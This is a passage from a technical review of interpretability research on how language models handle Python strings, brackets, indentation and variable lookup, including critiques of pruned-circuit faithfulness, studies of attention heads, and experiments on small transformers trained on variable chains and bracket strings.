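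The original model with 3,072 channels gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they were the same. Drori ran the pruning search 100 times, changing only the random starting point, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders were the same, so they followed the shortcut, while the original model's answers fitted the rule. The outcome also depended on the random starting point.

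A researcher who looked only at one of these circuits would wrongly conclude that the model used a shortcut. The same mistake was possible with the bracket circuit, which is why the long-list experiment on the complete model is important.

### How normalisation can help a small circuit

Drori suggested one way a circuit might reach a low loss too easily. Before calculating the logits, his models divide the final residual vector by a measure of its size. Removing most nodes shrinks the vector, so the division enlarges whatever is left.

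Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 to the signal for the right answer, for a total of 10, and the complete vector has a length of 40. Dividing by the length gives a signal of 0.25. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, their total is 1. But if the vector's length also falls to 4, the signal after division is still 0.25, so the two nodes appear to produce as much signal as all 20 did in the original model.

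To prevent this, Drori saved the original model's scaling factors and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the change improved the answers in the model with 3,072 channels but made them worse in the model with 1,024. He warned that lucky or unlucky pruning settings might explain the difference.

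Gao and colleagues use a similar normalisation and also rescale the pruned model's logits, so their circuits could benefit in the same way. They do not report a search with the original scaling factors.

### How far the criticism applies to the Python circuits

Drori did not examine the circuits for strings, brackets or variable types. His models had only two layers, fewer than the models that contain those circuits, and were trained on stories instead of Python. The use of zero ablation may matter more than either difference. He later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name.

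Drori's results show that this kind of search can produce misleading circuits, but not how often it does so with mean ablation on code. As he points out, they are not evidence against sparse training itself, because the problem he found is in the pruning.

Uniform attention shows why each circuit needs its own check. Both the bracket circuit and the pruned pronoun circuit have a head that attends equally to all tokens. But the complete code model fails on long lists, where the signal in its "list depth" channel weakens. A head that attended only to open brackets would not have this problem, so the bracket circuit's uniform attention is probably not a product of pruning.

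### Replies to the replication

One commenter on Drori's post thought the changes in nodes and attention patterns were a very clear demonstration, but was surprised that zero ablation had given smaller circuits than mean ablation. In the commenter's own experiments, mean ablation had generally given the smaller circuits.

Another commenter had seen similar problems when pruning other kinds of circuit, and blamed the removal of nodes that normally cancel the effects of others. For example, one node might add 2 to the logit of `when` after a female name, while another subtracts 2, so the two have no net effect in the complete model. If pruning removes only the second node, the circuit strongly favors `when` after female names, even though the complete model doesn't.

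The commenter proposed an adversarial test to catch such cases. After the search has chosen a circuit, an opponent switches some of the discarded nodes back on to raise the loss as much as possible. In the example, restoring the second node would remove the preference and show that the circuit is unfaithful. The opponent must choose the same nodes for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit fail.

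A third commenter questioned Drori's use of earlier work that got good results on vision tasks by pruning networks with random weights. The commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks contain small ones that can learn a task well, and argued that finding a usable screw among random pieces of metal does not make a real screw's shape uninformative. Drori replied that the hypothesis concerns small networks that researchers train after selecting them, while the networks he cited were not trained after pruning, and the commenter accepted the correction.

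Drori also wanted someone to check attribution graphs, another way of tracing circuits, though he expected them to be more faithful. These graphs are often built with substitute components called cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines them in a toy model whose mechanism is known. The transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that still matches the model's behaviour. This error would be serious for variable lookup, where the number of steps is part of the rule.

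### Interpreting weights without pruning

Studying single weights avoids the problem of discarded nodes, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this with sparse models from Gao and colleagues and from Drori.

They looked at the two neurons in the string circuit, one for double quotes and one for single quotes. The weights connecting them to residual channels 207 and 205, both of which appear in Gao and colleagues' diagram, scored 0.99 and 0.98. Short descriptions therefore account for almost all of these weights' effects on ordinary code, which supports the two neurons' proposed roles in the circuit. Other weights into the same neurons scored as low as 0.00 and 0.34.

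One weight in the string circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Descriptions based only on the current token miss this role. The best of them scored −0.98, because a quote token alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the description to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the score to 0.83.

Most descriptions covered only one token or its neighbours, and none involved tracking a state such as being inside an open string. The method therefore works better for local conditions than for rules that need a stack. A weight whose effect depends on bracket depth could have a clear role and still count as uninterpretable.

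The reported success rates depend on how strict the test is. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones. These figures match the paper's results for a single new sample of text. When the descriptions must hold on ten samples, the rates roughly halve for the sparse models and fall close to zero for the dense ones.

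### What a circuit has to show

*Causal Abstraction* sets the aim of finding an algorithm that is a faithful simplification of the model. For a pruned circuit's algorithm to meet that aim, the circuit's nodes should play the same roles in the complete model as they do in the circuit. Researchers should also test the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the complete model, and try inputs on which a shortcut would give a different answer from the algorithm.

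An average over ordinary prompts can hide disagreements between a circuit and its model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from their models, and concluded that the docstring circuit does not behave like the full model. Researchers should also repeat the search for a pruned circuit from different starting points, since Drori's searches found circuits with opposite behaviour.

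The three Python circuits have passed different parts of this examination:

| Evidence from the complete model | Closing strings | Bracket depth | Variable type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A channel behaves as described | Yes, inside and outside strings in ordinary code | Yes, its activation falls on long lists | Not reported |
| Simplifying a component as the account suggests does little damage | Yes, with a constant query | Yes, with layer 3 as a copy of layer 2's average | Not reported |
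| The account predicts new mistakes | Not reported | Yes, on long nested lists | Not reported |

There is good evidence that the complete model uses the averaging algorithm, at least as a major part of how it chooses between `]` and `]]`. The individual parts of the string circuit are well supported, but the explanation of how it works has not been tested by using it to predict the model's answers on unusual strings. The two-step lookup for variable types remains a plausible interpretation of a pruned circuit.

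## What is known about indentation

Researchers understand indentation less well than the other three behaviours. Two of the tasks for weight-sparse models concern it, but nobody has explained the circuits for those tasks by hand. In dense models, the most detailed evidence is about a single attention head.

### What the rule requires

To indent the next line correctly, a model needs to know how far the current line is indented, whether that line opens a block and, if it doesn't, whether the current block ends there. The code so far doesn't settle where the block ends, but Python limits the options by keeping a stack of the indents of all open blocks:

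```
levels = stack containing 0
for each new line with n leading spaces:
    if the line before opened a block:
        n must be larger than the top level; put n on top
    otherwise:
        remove every level larger than n; the top must now equal n
```

If the open blocks have indents of 0, 4 and 8, the line after an ordinary statement can start with 0, 4 or 8 spaces. Python ignores the indentation of blank lines, comments and lines inside open brackets.

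A model may not need the stack of indentation levels. In a file that always indents by four spaces, a line can be indented by any multiple of four up to the current indent. This shortcut fails only in irregular files. For example, if the levels are 0, 2 and 5, a line with four spaces is an error.

The tokeniser of the four-layer model that contains the docstring circuit can put a newline and the spaces after it in one token. One common token of this kind has three spaces and another has seven. They probably represent indents of four and eight spaces, because tokenisers usually attach the last space to the word that follows.

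With such tokens, the model doesn't have to count spaces. But it can't simply add four, because the tokens are separate vocabulary entries. It has to learn which token is one level deeper than which:

```
latest = the latest line-break token
if the current line ends in a colon: return deeper[latest]
otherwise: return latest, or a line-break token with fewer spaces
```

The table `deeper` maps the token with three spaces to the one with seven, and so on. A model could learn the common entries and still fail at unusual depths.

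Code models have to predict a lot of whitespace. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that whitespace makes up about 13 per cent of the tokens to predict in code with the tokenisers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and about 18 per cent with that of Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 3 per cent in Wikipedia text. Most of the whitespace tokens in code are newlines or indentation.

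*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes a training failure that shows how tokenisation can be confused with indentation. In this kind of training, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher that divides text into different tokens. Suppose the teacher writes eight spaces as one token and the student writes them as two tokens of four. After the student's first four spaces, the teacher's probabilities partly reflect how its tokeniser groups spaces, and the student can learn this as if it were information about indentation depth.

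In a run with GLM-Z1-9B, block-level indentation errors rose to 84 per cent and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49 to 9 per cent. Excluding whitespace-only positions, about 3.5 per cent of the positions in code, from the training signal prevented the errors. The faulty programs were still syntactically valid. Python allows a `return` either inside a loop or after it, so a model can obey the stack of indentation levels and still put a statement in the wrong block.

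### Head 1.4 on ordinary text

Head 1.4 does two things in the docstring circuit. In a follow-up study, researchers examined what it does on ordinary text by recording its attention from every position in 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the model's training data. This produced about 5 million rows of attention weights.

The researchers sorted the rows automatically into a few simple behaviours. A row received a label only if one behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of the pattern:

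- **Previous:** the head attends to the last few tokens.
- **Inactive:** it attends to the markers for the beginning and end of a text.
- **Previous and induction:** it mixes attention to recent tokens with basic induction.
- **Unknown:** the pattern fits none of these.

"Previous" was the most common label, followed by "inactive" and "unknown". The automatic labels did not include attention to more deeply indented lines. The researchers noticed it when they read individual examples, in which the head attended from one line-break token to an earlier one with more spaces. They called this "bigger indentation".

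The researchers did not count how often larger indentation occurs. About 87 per cent of rows for the line-break tokens with three and seven spaces remained unclassified, and they believed that larger indentation explained most of these. If so, it occurs in 44 to 87 per cent of the rows for these two tokens.

To test whether the behaviours matter, the researchers wrote prompts that resembled the training code, each of which brought out one behaviour. They then forced head 1.4 to attend only to the opening marker, at one position at a time. The table gives the results at the position where each behaviour occurs, first for the normal model and then for the altered one.

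| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, then 25% | 0.28, then 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100%, then 4% | 0.55, then 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100%, then 80% | 0.87, then 0.40 |

Bigger indentation affected accuracy most. Changing the head's attention at other positions in those prompts made almost no difference. The study measured accuracy and probability on these prompts, but not how much the behaviour lowers the model's loss on ordinary code. The prompts were chosen to bring the behaviour out, so its average effect is probably much smaller.

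The name "bigger indentation" can also mislead. At the position the researchers changed, the model has already read the line break and its spaces. The next token is the first word of the new line, so the experiment measures how well the model predicts that word, not how it predicts the indent.

This attention to more deeply indented lines could, for example, help the model recognise when a method in a class has ended. If method bodies are indented by eight spaces and a new line is indented by only four, a method has just ended and `def` is a likely first word. The researchers did not trace what the head copies from the deeper lines, and they made little progress on how it implements its different behaviours.

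The intervention also removes everything else that the head does at the line break. A more specific test would move the head's attention from the deeper line break to one with the same indent as the current line. If the model still predicted the right word, the extra depth would not matter.

### One head with several behaviours

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. An earlier study had found an attention head that helps measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On a wider range of text, the same head also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and links the pieces of long words.

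The researchers checked whether these behaviours were distinct inside the head. They took its queries, keys and outputs for strongly attended token pairs and projected them onto the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. A second head, known for picking answers to multiple-choice questions, formed one continuous cloud. The researchers' best guess is that this second head has one general behaviour, finding content that is about to be repeated.

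Head 1.4 could belong to either type. Induction at a line break and attention to a deeper line break might be separate mechanisms, or both might result from a loose search for similar lines. Luger and colleagues treat their projections as a source of hypotheses, since directions with a lot of variation do not necessarily affect attention. Still, the same check on head 1.4 would be easy to run, because the model is small and public.

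### Two tasks for weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues describe two tasks in their suite as tests of indentation. The first, `indent_for`, requires the model to predict the correct indentation after a `for` loop, and it comes closest to testing the rule. The team released its pruned circuits, so other researchers could examine the one for this task.

They would need prompts on which the rule and its shortcuts disagree. Besides producing four spaces after every colon, a model could use induction from the latest earlier colon, which copies the line break that followed it. Two short programs would separate all three procedures. The first is:

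```
if ready:
    for a in x:
```

The second is:

```
if ready:
    for a in x:
        check(a)
for b in y:
```

| Program | Rule | Four spaces after every colon | Induction from the latest earlier colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A file indented by two spaces per level would be a further test. The rule as stated adds four spaces, but a good model should follow the file's style, which would require working out the step from earlier blocks.

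The paper's table of tasks describes the second task, `while_return_true`, as predicting the correct indentation after a `while True` or `return True` statement. The main text instead describes it as predicting a colon after `while True` and a newline after `return True`. The experiment measured the probability of a colon, which agrees with the main text.

Both descriptions could be true if the newline token also included the next line's leading spaces. Another task in the suite has a closing parenthesis, a colon and a newline as a single continuation, so the tokeniser seems to merge newlines with some other characters, but the paper does not establish whether it merges them with the spaces that follow. As the main text describes it, the task tests whether a line should open a block, but not how far the next line is indented.

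### The bridge experiment

Gao and colleagues used `while_return_true` in their second bridge experiment, in which they changed a channel in a sparse model and translated the change into an existing dense model. A bridge connects the two models before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse.

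The team trained the sparse model and the bridges together, with three aims besides predicting code:

1. The translated activations should be close to the real ones, in both directions.
2. If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes the computation from the translated activations, the prediction should match the dense model's.
3. The same should hold when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

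The channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except` is at the input to the sparse model's last MLP layer. Its activation is strongly negative throughout such lines, all of which should end in a colon. The team ran the sparse model on code ending in `return True` and on the matching code with `while True`, and calculated how the channel differed at each token. The change they made to the dense model at token *t* was

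*α* (*s*<sub>while</sub>(*t*) − *s*<sub>return</sub>(*t*)) *r* **d**

where *s*(*t*) is the channel's activation, **d** is the channel's row in the decoder and *r* corrects for the different scales of the two models' activations. The steering strength *α* runs from 0, which means no change, to 1, which means the full difference.

The dense model's probability of a colon rose with *α*, though less steeply than the probability of a single quote in the first experiment. The team describes this as partially editing the dense model's representation.

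This is causal evidence that the dense model can use a signal for "this line should end in a colon", but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that signal. Some success was to be expected because the third training aim already rewards translations that make the dense model predict correctly, although the training translated whole sets of activations and never a change to one channel. The experiment also does not show how the first word of the line sets the channel, because the change came just before the last MLP layer, after all the attention layers had run.

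As the team describes it, the channel covers only some of the lines that open a block. Lines that begin with `for`, `def`, `class` or `with` need a colon too, so the models may have other channels for those. The `for` lines in the first task may depend on one of them.

### Partial evidence from other models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to trace a full circuit for Python indentation, but several describe how models represent or predict spacing.

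*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows a small language model through training. For each token in its context, it measures susceptibilities, which describe how different parts of the model respond when that kind of token becomes slightly more common in the training data. In a map of these measurements, some spacing tokens formed a separate "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin had, on average, more spacing tokens directly before them.

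The study concludes that the model develops some structure for distinguishing and counting spacing tokens, possibly spread across many attention heads. Counting would help a model whose tokeniser splits long indents into several tokens. However, runs of spaces also occur in tables and other aligned text. The map also does not identify which heads count or test whether later layers use the count.

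In a follow-up experiment, *Patterning* (2026) altered the spacing in the training data to stunt the fin. The paper presents this experiment as part of its evidence that targeted changes to the data have predictable effects on the structure that forms. The experiment connects the fin to the training text but does not show how the model counts.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to group tokens into clusters. In code, it finds one cluster for indents of four spaces and another for indents of eight, along with clusters for the opening brace of a block. The model therefore treats the two depths differently. But these clusters come from C-style languages, where braces mark the blocks and indentation is only a convention, whereas in Python the indentation determines which block a line belongs to.

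*Compressed code* (2026) examines only output probabilities. Spaces were more probable than tabs in all the models it tested, and the larger ones particularly favoured four spaces. In one comparison, a four-space indent was about 60 times as probable as a tab. Such a general preference could support the shortcut of producing four spaces after every colon, but it would not help the model choose between four, eight and twelve spaces.

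The closest probes on real Python measure bracket depth rather than indentation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained them on Pythia-160M, a small dense model. The probes were already right 86 per cent of the time at the input layer, largely because most tokens in the data are at shallow depths, so a high score there is weak evidence that the model computes depth.

A probe for indentation could succeed at a line-break token that includes its spaces simply because the token itself gives the indent. The colon at the end of a line would be a better place to probe, since the indent can reach that position only through an attention head. Researchers could then replace the indent stored at the colon with that of another line and check whether the indent of the model's next line changes by the same number of levels.

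## Training a model to look up variables

The models described so far learned from large collections of text or code, and each circuit explained a small part of what they could do. Wu and colleagues instead trained a transformer on variable lookup alone. It started from random weights and never saw English or ordinary Python, so everything it learned about variables came from the task. They also examined copies of the model from different points in training to see when each part of the mechanism appeared.

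The model resembles GPT-2 and has 37.8 million parameters. Its residual stream is 512 channels wide, like that of the docstring model, but the model has 12 layers instead of four. Each layer has an MLP as well as eight attention heads.

### Programs made of assignments

Each program has 16 assignments and then a query. Variables are single letters and values are single digits. Every character is one token, so an assignment always takes four: the name, the equals sign, the letter or digit on the right, and the newline. Here is a shortened program of this kind, with line numbers and spaces added:

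```
1  d = 7
2  e = d
3  a = 3
4  b = a
5  f = e
6  g = b
7  c = b
   #c:
```

The lookup rule starts at `c`. Line 7 sets `c` to `b`, line 4 sets `b` to `a`, and line 3 sets `a` to 3, so the answer is 3 after three steps, or "hops". The shortcut returns the number on line 1, which is 7. If the query were `#f:`, the rule would go from `f` to `e` to `d` and also return 7, so the query would not distinguish the rule from the shortcut.

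The remaining lines are distractors. The chain through `d`, `e` and `f` is separate from the one that leads to `c`, and `g` branches off at `b`. The dataset contains equal numbers of programs that need one, two, three and four hops.

In early experiments with simpler programs, models solved the task without tracking variables. They could, for example, pick the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made programs with several long chains. Each new line had a 30 per cent chance of assigning a digit and a 70 per cent chance of referring to an earlier variable. The chance of extending a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a three-step chain was 27 times as likely to grow as a one-step chain.

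This made the longest chain a poor guide but favoured another shortcut, answering with the number on line 1. Line 1 must assign a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to. Line 2 usually refers to line 1, and a chain that is longer early on tends to stay longer. The researchers chose the queried variable with the same preference for long chains, so the number on line 1 is often the answer.

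### Three phases of training

The researchers trained the model on 450,000 programs, going through the set 15 times, and tested it on 49,000 others. Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answers with a digit, but not one that depends systematically on the program |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gives the number on line 1 or line 2 |
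| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Follows the chain of assignments |

The steps missing from the table are the transitions between phases. In the first phase, the model learns only that the answer is a digit and not a letter. The digits it favours keep changing, and its accuracy is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

In the second phase, the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65 per cent of the time when it was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than on one-hop programs. A model that looked up variables step by step should do best on one-hop programs, because the answer is on the same line as the queried name. A model using the shortcut should do worse on them, because that line can be anywhere in the program. The errors therefore suggest that the model was using the shortcut.

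By the end of training, the model answered more than 99.9 per cent of the test programs correctly, with fewer than 50 mistakes. Its accuracy was high for every chain length and every position of the answer. Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases at similar times.

Wu and colleagues also held out 10 per cent of the possible pairs of variable and digit when training a model, and tested it on those pairs. It learned at almost the same rate and reached a similar accuracy, so the model doesn't need to have seen `a = 3` in training to use it.

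### Following the number through the layers

To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the queried chain and patched activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. In the example, line 3 would become `a = 5`, and a successful patch would change the answer from 3 to 5.

On programs that the shortcut could not solve, the number moved along the chain. In the example, it would start at the `3` on line 3 and go to the `a` at the end of line 4, the `b` at the end of line 7, the `c` in the query and finally the colon, where the model gives its answer. Patching individual heads showed which ones moved it:

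| Movement of the number | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop, from line 3 to line 4 in the example | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the final colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third hop. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores the number in a similar form at each stop, so one head can read it from any of them.

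The mechanism developed first for easier programs. Patching at the relevant positions had a high success rate for one-hop programs by about step 60,000. The positions for a second hop became important later. Those for third and fourth hops became important later still, and mattered less.

The evidence is weakest for four-hop programs. When the researchers patched the residual stream one position at a time, the signal disappeared after the first hop, although the model still answered these programs correctly. The number may be in several places by then, so replacing one copy has little effect, or the model may combine some of the steps. The patching results do not distinguish between these explanations.

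### Names as addresses

Patching a number shows where it goes but not what determines its destination, because the original and changed programs contain the same names.

Wu and colleagues propose that the model uses the residual stream as addressable memory. In a computer, a program retrieves a value by giving the address at which it is stored. In the model, the vector at the end of each assignment would contain both an address, the name on the left of the line, and a value. Once the number has moved along the example's chain, the memory would contain these entries:

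| Position | Name stored there | Number stored there |
|---|---|---|
| `3` on line 3 | `a` | 3 |
| `a` at the end of line 4 | `b` | 3 |
| `b` at the end of line 7 | `c` | 3 |

A head at the end of line 4 would fill the second entry by looking up the stored name `a` on line 3 and copying the number, much as heads do in the docstring and variable-type circuits.

To test for the two kinds of information, the researchers reduced the vectors at the ends of lines to their 256 main directions of variation. They trained one classifier to read the number on the line and another to read the name on its left, penalizing each for using more directions. The number classifier used 10 directions and the name classifier used 26. In the vectors that enter layer 6, different numbers and names formed separate clusters by the end of training.

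Swapping only the 10 number directions or only the 26 name directions between programs changed the model's answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases for numbers and 87 per cent for names. Later layers therefore use both kinds of information. But these rates are well below the model's 99.9 per cent accuracy, so the selected directions probably miss part of the information they use.

The experiments do not directly show heads comparing one name with another. *Assign and Add* (2026) provides evidence of such comparisons in a smaller problem, where a transformer looks up variables and adds their values. After the first layer, each constant in an assignment carries a transformed copy of its variable's name, and the equals sign that ends the addition carries similar copies of the names to be added. The second layer's attention scores, calculated from its weights, were clearly higher for matching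 names. This lookup involves only one hop, but it works the way the memory account requires.

### Running the program forwards

The lookup rule starts with the queried variable and works backwards. The model cannot do this on the program's lines because the query comes after them and attention only carries information forwards. Changing `#c:` to `#f:` therefore cannot affect any vector on lines 1 to 7. If the number 3 reaches the end of line 7 when the query is `c`, it also does when the query is `f`.

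This part of the mechanism is therefore closer to the way Python runs a program:

```
memory = empty
for each line, name = source:
    if source is a digit: memory[name] = source
    otherwise: memory[name] = memory[source]
return memory[queried name]
```

This forward procedure always gives the same answer as the lookup rule on these programs, but it stores a number for each variable instead of keeping track of one name. The patching results support the forward procedure for the first hops, since the vectors at the ends of lines carry the number itself. Unlike the code above, the model processes all the lines at once, and the number moves further along each chain in later layers.

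Wu and colleagues interpret their results differently, concluding that the model tracks only the assignments that matter for the answer. They had expected it to build up a record of all the variables, so they trained linear probes to read that record from the vector at each newline. Even at the best layer, the probes found the right value for only 31 per cent of the assigned variables and the complete record in 9 per cent of cases.

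However, the query determines which assignments matter, and the vectors at earlier newlines can't contain any information about the query. We would also expect low scores if the model stored its numbers across the program, one at the end of each line. The probe results are evidence against a complete table at any single position, but not against forward execution. Researchers could test for forward execution by probing the end of each distractor line for the number that the line's own variable holds.

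### What happens to the shortcut

The shortcut persists after the later mechanism develops. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two to four hops, the number still goes straight to the final colon in layer 1, long before the heads that follow chains become active. For programs with the answer on line 1, patching the colon's vector in layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80 per cent of cases, and this remained true until the end of training.

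The model kept one of its two early shortcuts but largely stopped using the other, the one for line 2. Patching the same vector worked for answers on line 2 early in training but stopped working later, when the number began to move along the chain instead.

Wu and colleagues describe the result as cumulative learning, in which the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when it would be wrong. Their tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines support the claim that the shortcut remains in use:

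| Position of the answer | Accuracy at other program lengths |
|---|---|
| Line 2 or later | Stays high |
| Line 1 | Falls sharply below 14 lines and above 17 |

A model that applied the lookup rule to every program would do equally well on both rows. The failures also suggest that the general mechanism doesn't take over when the shortcut fails. Training may never have extended the mechanism to answers on line 1, because the shortcut already got most of those right by the second phase, leaving few errors to correct.

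The fixed format may explain why the shortcut depends on length, though this is less certain. In a program with *n* assignments, the digit on line 1 is 4*n* tokens before the final colon. That is 64 tokens in every training program, but only 32 in a program with eight assignments. The model's position encoding makes attention sensitive to such distances, so a head could learn to look about 64 tokens back. Blocking the shortcut's heads on programs of normal length would show whether the general mechanism can find an answer on line 1 without them.

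### Chains longer than those in training

The model saw chains of at most four hops in training, but Wu and colleagues tested it on chains of up to 13. It remained accurate at every length unless the answer was on one of the first two lines, in which case accuracy fell as the chains grew. This suggests that the model learned a general procedure rather than a separate one for each number of hops it saw in training.

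The longest chains are easier than they appear. In a program with the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain takes up all but three, so the program has at most four digits and the answer is always at the start of the longest chain. The researchers designed their training programs to prevent the model from relying on the shortcut of picking that digit, but the shortcut would give the right answer for every 16-assignment program with a 13-hop chain. Longer programs with two 13-hop chains would be a better test.

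The chain-following heads that Wu and colleagues identified are in layers 6 to 9 and move the number about one hop per layer. At that rate, a 12-layer model could not complete 13 hops, so either the model handles long chains in another way or its heads can cover several hops at once.

The results also do not show what happens when a program assigns the same variable twice, which the analysis of the variable-type circuit also left open. The programs' grammar permits reassignment, but the example programs assign each variable only once, and the researchers do not report accuracy separately for reassigned variables.

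### Variable lookup in pretrained models

Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn multi-step lookup from examples, without any component designed for it, but models trained on real code may not learn the same mechanism. Their model had to follow chains to reduce its errors, while a model trained on ordinary code can often predict the next token from the surrounding text. Real programs also have functions, longer names and lines of varying length. The first-line shortcut came from the way the researchers generated their programs, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

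In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) tested single steps in real code by hiding one use of a variable and having models fill in its name. They then disabled the eight heads that attended most strongly from the uses of variables to their definitions. On Python, this lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 0.890 to 0.853 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.335 to 0.265. Disabling eight random heads instead lowered the scores to 0.882 and 0.295, respectively.

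Heads that connect a variable to its definition therefore help, but the Qwen model remained accurate without the eight strongest. The correct answer in the test is also a name, not a value, so a model can succeed by choosing a name that fits the context. The test does not show whether the heads work together over several assignments.

Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. They tested 13 pretrained models on programs that mix two or three chains of assignments. Each chain starts with a word instead of a digit, as in `K = apple`, and every later line copies the variable before it. The models could follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with 80 per cent accuracy. With three chains, where guessing would be right a third of the time, Qwen3-8B scored 83.5 per cent on three-line chains and 41.5 per cent on five-line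 ones.

More layers did not help much. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, with 32 layers, and the 32-billion-parameter version, with 64, both reached about 2.6 lines. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached only 4.0 lines.

Jin and colleagues patched Qwen3-8B much as Wu and colleagues had patched their model, but found a different mechanism. The word at the start of the chain stayed where it was until about layer 32 of 36, and the model then copied it directly to the query. Before that, the model had built up information at the query about which chain it belonged to, starting with the nearest assignment. This is closer to the backward lookup rule than to the forward relay in Wu and colleagues' model.

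The model also did part of the lookup at the program's own lines. Jin and colleagues could read which chain a line belonged to from the vector at that line, but only as far as the fourth line. These vectors encoded the identity of the chain rather than the word itself, and the model could resolve only one or two more assignments at the query.

They then added a small trainable adjustment, called a LoRA, at the input to layer 14 and left the rest of the model unchanged. If *h* is the vector at one position, the adjustment replaces it with

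*sh* + *BAh*

where *s* is a single number and *A* and *B* are matrices that pass the information through only eight dimensions. It has 65,537 trainable values, less than 0.01 per cent of the model's size, and cannot move information between positions. After training on the task, it raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5 to 99 per cent.

With the adjustment, the lines passed the identity of their chain much further. The identity was readable up to the fifth line after layer 16 and up to the sixteenth after layer 22. It moved faster than one line per layer because heads in the later layers attended up to seven lines back along the same chain. Something similar could explain how Wu and colleagues' model follows 13 hops, but nobody has tested that.

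When Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line that defined its variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level when there are two chains. Blocking the same connections in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98 per cent or more. The relay therefore depends on the connections in layers 14 to 22 and finishes before the late layers copy the word.

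The adjustment acts on each position separately, so the unchanged attention heads must carry out the relay. Jin and colleagues also repeated the training on earlier versions of an OLMo model. With the adjustment, the version pretrained on 84 billion tokens could follow 10.2 lines, and the version pretrained on 336 billion could follow 23.7. The unadjusted versions stayed below two. Pretraining seems to build components that can follow long chains, but the model makes little use of them by default.

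## Training models on bracket strings

Training a small model on one task also makes brackets easier to study. Researchers use Dyck strings, which contain only correctly nested brackets. Dyck-(*k*, *D*) is the set of such strings with *k* types of bracket and a nesting depth of at most *D*. Which bracket should close in a Dyck string depends only on the earlier brackets, whereas in Python the words between brackets can give a model other clues.

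The stack rule also has an exact state after every token. For the unfinished string `([]{}`, the states are:

| Latest token | Depth | Top of the stack | Tokens back to it | Correct closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | 0 | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `[` | 0 | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | 2 | `)` |
| `{` | 2 | `{` | 0 | `}` |
| `}` | 1 | `(` | 4 | `)` |

A model could solve Gao and colleagues' list task by tracking only nesting depth. With several types of bracket, it must also track the type of the last opening bracket that hasn't been closed. The shortcut of matching the most recent opening bracket, even if it has already been closed, fails in the third and fifth rows.

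### What a fixed-size transformer can compute

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that some transformers cannot follow the stack rule at unlimited depth. Its strongest result is for transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, one can fix some of the tokens in a long string so that they capture nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other tokens, however long the string is. Those other tokens still determine whether the brackets balance, so the model must get some strings wrong, even with one type of bracket.

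Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention, which real transformers use and which spreads its weight over many positions. Changing one token before the end of a string of *n* tokens changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If the next closing bracket depends on a distant `(`, replacing that `(` with `[` should change the answer, but in a long string it barely changes the final vector. The model therefore can't be confident and right about both strings. It could still rank the right bracket slightly higher each time, so the proof limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. The averaging circuit in Gao and colleagues' model has a similar weakness on long lists.

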